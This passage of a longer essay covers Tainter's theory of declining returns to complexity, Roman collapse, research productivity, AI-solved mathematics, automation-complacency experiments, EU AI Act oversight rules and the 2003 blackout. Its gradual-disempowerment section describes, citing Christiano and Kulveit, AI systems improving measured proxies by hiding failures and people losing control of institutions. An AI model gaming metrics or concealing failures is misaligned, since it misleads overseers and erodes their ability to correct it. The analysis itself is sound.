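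Emperors made up the difference by putting less silver in the coins. The denarius, the coin used to pay the troops, averaged about 92 percent silver under Nero in the first century, 76 percent under Marcus Aurelius in the second and 58 percent under Septimius Severus around the year 200. By the 260s, a newer coin that was supposed to be worth two denarii contained less than 5 percent silver. A measure of wheat that normally cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301.

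Diocletian and Constantine then rescued the empire by making it more complex. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and Diocletian may have doubled the bureaucracy. Neither change added land or increased harvests. Taxes rose so much that in some provinces people abandoned between a third and a half of the farmland, which left fewer people to pay them. In 378, Balkan miners joined the invading Visigoths en masse. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476.

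If Tainter is right, at least some people should have been better off after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, and he gives evidence that they were. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced it resisted invaders more successfully, at lower cost. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then poorer again after the emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. The North African case is some of the better evidence in the book, because the same region lost the taxes and then got them back. But the war of reconquest could also have made the region poorer.

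Tainter says a quantitative test is impossible because no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed for one. Historians can estimate the number of Roman soldiers and measure the silver in a coin, but they can't measure the value of a peaceful frontier, so the Roman evidence covers costs much better than benefits. Plague is also a competing explanation for some of the same facts. An outbreak from about 165 to 180 killed up to a quarter or a third of the people in some areas, and plague returned in the 250s. A smaller population defending the same frontier would have paid more per head even if the government had added no officials.

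### Rival explanations, and states that cut back

Historians have blamed collapses on causes such as drought, invaders, natural disasters and class conflict. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, argues that societies had usually coped with the same troubles for centuries, often by becoming more complex, so none of these causes explains on its own why a society collapsed when it did. Tainter makes a similar argument against these explanations before presenting his own theory.

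The objection also applies to Tainter, though. Augustus complained about shortages of money almost 500 years before the western empire fell. Tainter can reply that declining returns only make a society vulnerable, and that a crisis then causes the collapse. This reply is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute because it allows almost any delay between declining returns and collapse.

Roman prefers explanations in which several causes feed back on one another. Roman and Palmer (2019) built such a model for Rome, with army size and coinage debasement as important variables. They concluded that the policies needed to prevent decline would have required strong central control. If so, even the remedy would have taken substantial resources to maintain.

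Scholars don't agree on the alternatives either. *How Civilizations Fall*, which proposes a rival theory, points out that contributors to another survey of collapses, also published in 1988, explained broadly similar breakdowns in widely different ways. Declining returns do not always end in collapse. Tainter thinks that a society can collapse only if no neighbour is strong enough to take over. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires had strong neighbours and lost territory bit by bit.

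Measurement is a more basic problem. Tainter's complexity covers farming, mining, schooling, research and government, and the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten reasonably calls this loose. Returns may well fall in each of these activities, but there is no common unit for adding them up. Without one, nobody can say where a society is on the curve, and a government can't use the theory to judge whether its next department would bring high or low returns.

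Some states have also simplified without collapsing. In Tainter's history of Rome, Hadrian gave up his predecessor's conquests in Mesopotamia and Assyria, and the next emperor, Antoninus Pius, tried to reduce the number of officials and sold some of the imperial estates. Antoninus left 675 million denarii in the treasury, a reserve that his successor used up meeting the costs of plague and war. In later work Tainter discussed a more drastic example, the Byzantine Empire of the seventh century, which lost much of its territory to Arab armies and survived with a simpler administration and soldiers who lived partly off their own land. The Byzantines simplified only after disaster had left them little choice.

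### Whether research has declining returns too

Tainter allowed that a major invention or a new source of energy can raise marginal returns for a while, as coal and oil did, before they start to fall again. How long a society can keep raising returns this way depends on the resources each new invention requires.

Tainter was not hopeful, and cited the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research spending has to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year to raise productivity by 2 percent, everybody must eventually be a scientist. For example, if researchers start as 1 percent of a workforce of constant size and their number grows by 4.5 percent a year, they make up the entire workforce after about 105 years.

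Tainter later returned to the question with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo. *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010) compares the number of American patents with the number of inventors behind them to test whether innovation is likely to remain as productive as it has been. In a related book chapter, *Productivity of Invention*, they conclude that the usual optimism about future innovation "may be unwarranted". Patents are a rough measure of invention, however. One patent may cover a new class of drugs and another a slightly different bottle cap, and companies' reasons for applying change over time. If inventors produce fewer but better patents each, counting patents will make them look less productive than they are.

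In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors published a study that avoids some of these problems. They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. They did this for the American economy as a whole, for individual companies, and for fields where progress has a natural measure, such as crop yields and computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by half roughly every 13 years.

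This evidence is much stronger than anything available for Rome, and it fits the middle of Tainter's curve, where each unit of effort achieves less but the total still rises. It doesn't show that any country has reached the peak. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find also depends partly on measuring progress in percentages, which treats going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 the same as going from one billion to two billion. If the economists had counted transistors added per researcher, they would have found that productivity rose enormously. Percentages are probably the better choice for a study of economic growth, which is also measured in percentages.

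### Mathematics in 2026

Recent progress in mathematics runs counter to the pattern of declining returns. In mid-2025, the headline news was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) finds no precedent for this in the history of science.

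The cost per result is also low. OpenAI estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total at its ordinary prices, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 more results, after putting about 4,000 problems to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results solve the whole problem and another 27 percent solve special cases, and it puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

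That figure may exclude the cost of failed attempts. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about eleven times more, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is at most a few weeks of a mathematician's salary, and mathematicians had been unable to solve many of these problems for decades. So a steep fall in research productivity can reverse, at least in one field.

It is harder to say how long the reversal will last. A new method solves the easier problems first, and Tainter would expect the rest to take more resources to solve. Returns might not start declining again for a while if the models keep improving.

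Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a theorem has almost no running costs. Once proved, "it stays proven", as djbinder puts it, whereas a tax office needs staff and a budget every year. So if AI finds proofs cheaply, that is good evidence that it can raise the returns on research, but weaker evidence that it can stop institutions from becoming more expensive to run.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as a return. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. By that standard, 372 new papers are worth little until people have understood them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the results but also sees human understanding as the bottleneck. He knows of no direct practical use for any of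 the results yet, but is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to hand over the understanding and the applications as well.

Collas's view seems too strict, since people use many theorems whose proofs they have never read. But his distinction matters for oversight, because AI has made mathematical results much easier to produce without making them correspondingly easier for people to understand.

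### Cheaper complexity

Suppose AI halves the running cost of each department in the invented society, from 10 to 5. With four departments, the society then has 60 left over each year instead of 40. In this version, AI postpones the limit, and the society could survive a much worse emergency.

But suppose the society expands to six departments because they have become cheaper. The total benefit is 70 and the cost is 30, so 40 is left over, the same as before AI, because the expansion has used up the saving. The society also now depends on AI. If the systems fail or their supplier raises the price, each department costs 10 again and only 10 is left over, too little for the emergency that costs 35.

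A society can end up with six departments without anyone choosing that total, because each one may benefit the people who set it up or be a sensible response to a competitor. Woods described the same pressure at a smaller scale in his law of stretched systems. How strong the pressure is remains an empirical question, and people sometimes resist it, as Antoninus Pius did when he saved money instead of spending it.

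AI might also increase the benefits of complexity, which would move the peak of the curve to the right. In that case, six departments might be a good idea. Coal and oil did something similar, and the industrial societies that depend on them are far more complex and far richer than Rome. Unlike coal and oil, AI consumes energy rather than supplying it, though it may help engineers find cheaper sources. Gilbert reports in *Fragile & Impermanent*, an article from Tainter's university, that Tainter believes the fate of complex societies rests largely on how they use energy. If Tainter is right, AI's effect on energy use and supply could matter a good deal.

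This arithmetic and Tainter's theory deal with what complexity costs, not whether anyone can supervise the departments, and an institution can be affordable but impossible to understand. In Rome the two problems were connected. An emperor who wanted more administration had to hire more administrators, each of whom understood at least part of the system. The expense limited how far the administration could outgrow the people who knew how it worked. If software does the administering, that limit weakens, because a government can add rules and procedures without adding anyone who knows them.

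### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers expect this process to go much further, until people no longer control the institutions they live under. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such outcomes systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into the economy and the state. People can lose control even if each AI system does its job, as they come to depend on AI for more and more of their thinking and so many parties share responsibility that it is hard to hold anyone to account.

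In a 2019 essay called "What failure looks like", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force wants to prevent crime, but it might have to measure its success by complaints and how safe people say they feel. A sufficiently capable system could improve both numbers by hiding the force's failures. Companies could similarly raise profits by manipulating customers or regulators. At first people would notice and correct the worst cases. Over time the corrections would also rely on measurements and AI, and human reasoning would have less and less influence over society's direction.

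Jan Kulveit and five co-authors gave the idea its current name, and a fuller mechanism, in the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They start from the premise that states and companies serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, the need weakens, and so does the pressure to treat people well. Votes and laws remain, but changes in the economy and in government reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn their money from AI can pay for political influence, and governments that live on taxes from those companies have less reason to listen to everybody else. Competition puts any firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage. The paper argues that the eventual loss of control could be permanent.

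In Tainter's account, Roman peasants could hurt the state by leaving their fields, because the state depended on what they grew. Their withdrawal helped bring the system down to a size that local people could support. But if institutions can run without human labour, people who withdraw do them little damage, and the complexity stays.

An obvious objection is that people will have AI too. Someone whose AI works faithfully on their behalf could have it read every new regulation, compare the police statistics with other evidence, and explain the result in plain language. In the coverage model, each citizen's checking capacity would rise along with the load. This seems to me the right place to look for a solution, but citizens would need AI about as capable as the systems that governments and companies use, and some way of checking that it worked in their interest. They would also have to act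 together on what it told them, because even an honest adviser may tell each company that it will lose business unless it automates as fast as its rivals.

People can also have power without being useful as workers. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote and many own property. If ordinary people owned shares in the companies that ran on AI, they could in principle live well and keep control of those companies. But property and voting rights depend on institutions continuing to enforce them. Among states that live mainly on oil, Norway is a stable democracy, but many others, which need little from their taxpayers, have been much less accountable to them.

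The remaining objection is that gradual change gives people many chances to notice it, and elections, courts and strikes have reversed plenty of bad trends. Tainter is fairly relaxed about present dangers for a similar reason. He told Gilbert that humanity "tends to muddle through", and Gilbert notes that tipping points in recorded history often took centuries to unfold. That may be less reassuring for AI, which has gone from failing at multiplication to solving famous open problems within a few years. Slowness also helps only if people keep the ability to change course. Roman emperors had generations to act, but the sweeping reforms Diocletian eventually chose made the burden heavier.

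Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast, with a plausible mechanism but very little direct evidence. Kulveit and his co-authors reason from how institutions have depended on people in the past, and no country has yet run its economy or government mainly without people. Parts of the argument can be tested sooner. If it is right, workers' share of income should fall as AI spreads, and governments that depend less on taxing wages should become less responsive to voters. Either trend could have other causes, so researchers would need to compare countries or industries that adopted AI at different speeds.

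## Experiments on people who supervise automation, 1993 to 2026

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people monitor a reliable machine poorly and take over from it badly, but she had few direct experiments to cite. Psychologists have since run many, at first with simple flight simulators and later with doctors, recruiters and AI. The results mostly support her, though how badly people do depends heavily on their other tasks and on how the machine fails.

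### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of an automated system by a person who has come to rely on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Over two experiments, they tested 40 volunteers in four half-hour sessions each. In the main experiment, the volunteers used a personal computer to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and watch engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. When it missed one, the volunteer was supposed to notice and press a key.

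The routine caught either 14 or 9 out of every 16 malfunctions. Its detection rate stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine switched caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33 percent for those whose routine stayed constant.

Some people in the steady group had a routine that was consistently bad, and they monitored it about as poorly as the others monitored a good one, so justified trust in a reliable routine does not fully explain the poor monitoring. More likely, people in the steady group decided early on how much attention the gauges needed and had no reason to reconsider, whereas those whose routine kept changing had a reason every ten minutes. Neglecting the joystick also had immediate consequences, while missing a gauge did not.

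The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". He argued that someone with three tasks should look less often at the task a machine usually handles, and that even an ideal monitor would miss some failures. His argument is fair for the more reliable routine, but a 33 percent detection rate is harder to defend when people are supervising a routine that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions.

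When watching the gauges was their only job, volunteers caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. In an earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic display, people with a computer aid were no worse at catching the problems it missed than people without one. A supervisor with a single system to watch may therefore do well, at least for a while. But an organisation that automates part of somebody's job usually gives them something else to do, which recreates the conditions in which monitoring was worst.

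### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how they put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only their instruments. Everyone had gauges that were always right, and the researchers had told them so.

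When the aid failed to flag an event, volunteers who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for volunteers without an aid. The failures were errors of omission. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, volunteers followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, which is an error of commission.

These figures cover only the occasions when the aid failed. A real aid is right most of the time, so it can still be worth having. The participants were also students rather than pilots, but experience seems to help less than one might hope. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it. They found automation bias in experts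 too, and concluded that instructions did not prevent it.

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists much less, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

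Language models can have a similar effect. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues released in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, while the others scored about 85 percent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to judge its output. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm from bad advice from the loss of good advice.

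### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Manzey, combined the results of 18 experiments to see whether people cope worse with failures when the machine does more of the job. They ranked the systems in each experiment by how much the machine did, then correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 would mean that it always went with worse performance.

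While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. Only nine experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown. Five found that more automation made people worse at taking over, three found essentially no relationship, and one found a slight effect in the opposite direction.

The decline appeared much steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible reason is that people lose track of the situation when they only approve actions instead of choosing them. This matters for AI agents, which choose actions and carry them out. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, and because it is based on ranks, it doesn't measure how large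 the decline was.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, and they share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They are probably right that nobody should use these numbers to estimate the size of the effect in a control room, but the general pattern does appear in real accidents.

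### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting speeds. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

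When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was undamaged and in level flight with working engines, but its airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute. The crew could have kept the wings level and left the nose and the engine power roughly where they were. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not work out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

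French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The warnings did not help much either, because the computer treated measured speeds below a certain value as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back.

The crew noticed the disconnection and took over within seconds, so this was not the 1993 kind of complacency. They lacked practice and an understanding of what the aircraft was doing, and they had very little time to acquire either. The handover was dangerous but survivable, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising in similar Airbuses and landed safely.

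### Do doctors lose skill?

The accident raises the question of whether experts lose a skill once a machine helps them with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

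The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

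The clinics did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that a seasonal change or a general trend could also explain the decline. A heavier workload could too, since tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The analysis covers 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each clinic. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

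It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which are the more worrying kind, and they found six cancers before and eight after. But both are rare enough that a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

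| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate, though three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the before-and-after odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data seem to rule out a decline that large, at least in these doctors and for polyps of this size. They do not rule out a smaller decline.

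*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, likewise calls their results reassuring. The evidence for deskilling among these doctors is therefore mixed, and the Norwegian trial makes the Polish result less worrying than it first looked. None of these studies followed doctors who trained with AI from the beginning, the group that Bainbridge's argument about later generations concerns.

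### The price of attention

People who can check a machine may still decide it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic model of this decision, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises. In their model, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking the AI carefully as it becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

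Suppose a worker reviews AI output, and checking an item carefully takes effort that the worker values at a dollar. If the worker checks carefully, they catch every error. Otherwise, they submit whatever the AI produced. The employer can't see how carefully the worker checks, so it pays for each item that turns out to be correct.

If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, looking carefully raises the chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $10 to justify a dollar of effort. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the payment must be at least $100. Suppose each missed error costs the employer $500.

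| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct item | Loss that checking prevents, per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $50 |
| 1% | $100 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.50 |

At a 10 percent error rate, the employer should pay for checking. At 0.1 percent, checking prevents less damage than the effort costs, so nobody should do it. The paradox is in the middle row, where a dollar of effort would prevent $5 of damage, but the employer would have to pay $100 to get that effort. The employer may accept the errors, delay using the AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

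Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that if pay depends only on whether the results are correct, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for any such payment rule, not just a fixed payment per correct item. But their lower bound for more elaborate payment rules grows much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the fixed payment grows a hundredfold, while the logarithm in their general formula only triples. A well-designed contract might therefore remain affordable at lower error rates than the table suggests.

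The model also assumes that pay can't go below zero. If the employer could pay a little over a dollar an item and fine the worker a little over $100 for each missed error, a perfect checker would never pay the fine, and the middle row would be easy to fix. Real checkers make honest mistakes, so few would accept such a contract. But professionals already face something like the fine, because a doctor who misses a tumour can be sued and many people take pride in careful work.

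There is some direct evidence that people put in less effort when they have better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) also identify incentives as a reason people follow AI advice when their own judgement would have been better.

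Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for workers to catch. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and the worker gets $20 for catching one, checking an average item carefully is worth $1, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The planted errors need to look real, or people will learn to recognize them, and someone has to make sure the errors never reach a customer or patient. Besides giving workers a financial incentive, planted errors might help them stay attentive, since the volunteers in 1993 watched best when the machine's behavior gave them a reason to keep looking.

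### Why flying became safer anyway

Commercial aviation is heavily automated and very safe, which is surprising if people supervise automation poorly. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight was about one in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, almost forty times lower. Autopilots and flight computers took over much of the flying between those periods.

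Both findings can be true, because fewer emergencies can outweigh worse responses to them. Suppose an airline has 100 dangerous situations a year and its crews fail to recover from 2 percent of them, so it has two accidents a year. If automation cuts the dangerous situations to ten, and out-of-practice crews now fail to recover from 6 percent of them, accidents fall from two a year to 0.6.

Automation is only one of the reasons flying became safer. Engines became more reliable, crews learned to work together better, and investigators studied accidents so that manufacturers and airlines could fix the causes. Some of the most valuable devices, such as those that warn of high ground ahead, act as a check on pilots, who still do the flying. Even so, aviation's record is strong evidence against any claim that weaker human monitoring must make a system less safe. The record is less reassuring for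 systems that change every week, because aviation had decades to learn from accidents involving aircraft that changed slowly.

### Training, rotation and forced practice

Pilots also practise in simulators, and training that includes failures seems to work better than a warning. In an experiment that Elin Bahner and colleagues published in 2008, volunteers who experienced an aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

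Handing the task back to people for a while also helps. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers who took over the gauges by hand for ten minutes partway through were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

Hands-on practice may not preserve every kind of skill, though. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, despite using it infrequently. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer or recognising a failed instrument. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so if they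 did lose skill, regular unaided practice did not prevent it.

Rotation is less well tested as a cure for complacency. The 1993 effect appeared after about 20 minutes, which suggests that short shifts might help. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. But someone who takes over a power plant or a half-finished operation needs time to find out what is going on.

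All of these measures take up time that automation was supposed to save, but professional bodies can require them anyway. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers maintaining competence as well as acquiring it. Without a rule like that, the pressures that Rasmussen described give managers a reason to skip practice sessions.

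### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Companies that build them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers should be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
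- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

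People can probably do some of this. They can realistically stop a system wherever that is safe, and a recruiter can override a ranking after reading the applications. Noticing malfunctions is much harder if the system rarely fails and the overseer has other work, as in the 1993 experiment. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak defence against it. The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training, and the wrong advice still seems to have misled them.

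For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared crews of two with individuals, the second person did not reduce automation bias. Two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake, so the rule would do more good if each examined the evidence separately before seeing the system's answer.

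Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a detection rate that overseers must reach. A company could satisfy the design requirements and still give a reviewer thirty seconds per case. Regulators could plant errors, much as airports do, and count how many the overseers catch.

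## Power grids, spare capacity and blackouts, 1996 to 2026

People and automatic equipment have run electricity grids together for decades, and investigators usually publish a detailed report when a grid collapses. Grids are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so a fault in one place can affect another almost at once. In August 1996, a cascade of failures in western North America cut power to 7.5 million customers. Two later blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, are more useful for judging oversight, because operators had about an hour to act in 2003 and about a minute in 2025.

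### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce nearly all of it at the moment people use it. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second. This frequency rises when generators produce more than people are using and falls when they produce less. Power spreads over every available path, so operators can't choose which line it takes. If one line fails, the others immediately carry more.

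A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath. Voltage also has to stay within limits, and it depends on reactive power, the energy that alternating-current equipment needs for its electric and magnetic fields. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, while heavily loaded lines consume it, which lowers the voltage. Because reactive power doesn't travel far on a busy grid, nearby equipment has to supply or absorb it.

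The division of labour between people and machines depends mostly on how much time there is.

| Time available | Who or what acts | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction of a second | Protection relays | Detect a short circuit and disconnect the line |
| Seconds | Automatic controls | Adjust generators, or cut off some customers if the frequency falls too far |
| Minutes | Operators, with software | Estimate the state of the grid, change generators' output, switch equipment |
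| Up to half an hour | Operators | Restore the safety margin after a failure |

The safety margin follows a rule called N-1, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. Suppose three identical lines can each carry up to 100 units and are carrying 200 in total. If one fails, the other two carry 100 each, which is just within their limit. If the total is 240, each line carries only 80, but losing one would push the other two to 120. An operator who looks only at the present loads would miss this danger, so control rooms use software to test what would happen if each important part failed.

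After a failure, American operators had at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report, *August 14th Blackout*. If nothing else worked, they could deliberately cut off customers, which engineers call load shedding.

### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the program that raised alarms stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, the power company that ran the grid in northern Ohio. The rest of the system mostly kept collecting accurate data, but without alarms the operators would have had to search through many screens to notice a change. Nobody had set up an alarm to warn them if the alarm program failed.

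The main server failed at 14:41. A backup took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could now take up to 59 seconds. Pens on some of the paper charts drew flat lines, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

The computers paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The staff saw that the programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not check with the operators, who first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42.

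FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, much like the students in the flight simulator whose aid failed to flag an event. At 14:32 American Electric Power, the neighbouring company, phoned to say that a line between the two systems had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. When the neighbour called again at 15:19, they repeated that they saw no problem. This misled the neighbour's staff into dismissing their own accurate reading as a "fluke".

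A third organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had stopped working because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix the problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the software failed again because it had no information about another line failure. MISO did not have it fully working until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

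### The hour in which people could have acted

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | The first major line fails, at 44% of its rating | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | The second fails, at 88% | Nobody notices |
| 15:41 | The third fails, at 93% of its emergency rating | A minute later, an operator tells IT that something is seriously wrong |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are overloaded and failing | The shift supervisor warns his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
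| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails, overloaded | The last chance to prevent the cascade has gone |

The first three lines failed because each touched a tree that had grown too tall, not because they were overloaded. All three were below their emergency limits. Heat and sagging may have contributed, but the task force blamed the trees. Before 15:05 the grid still met the N-1 rule.

Physical overload came later. The power that the three lines had carried moved to smaller lines, sixteen of which eventually failed. One ran at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating until it disconnected, two seconds before Sammis–Star did.

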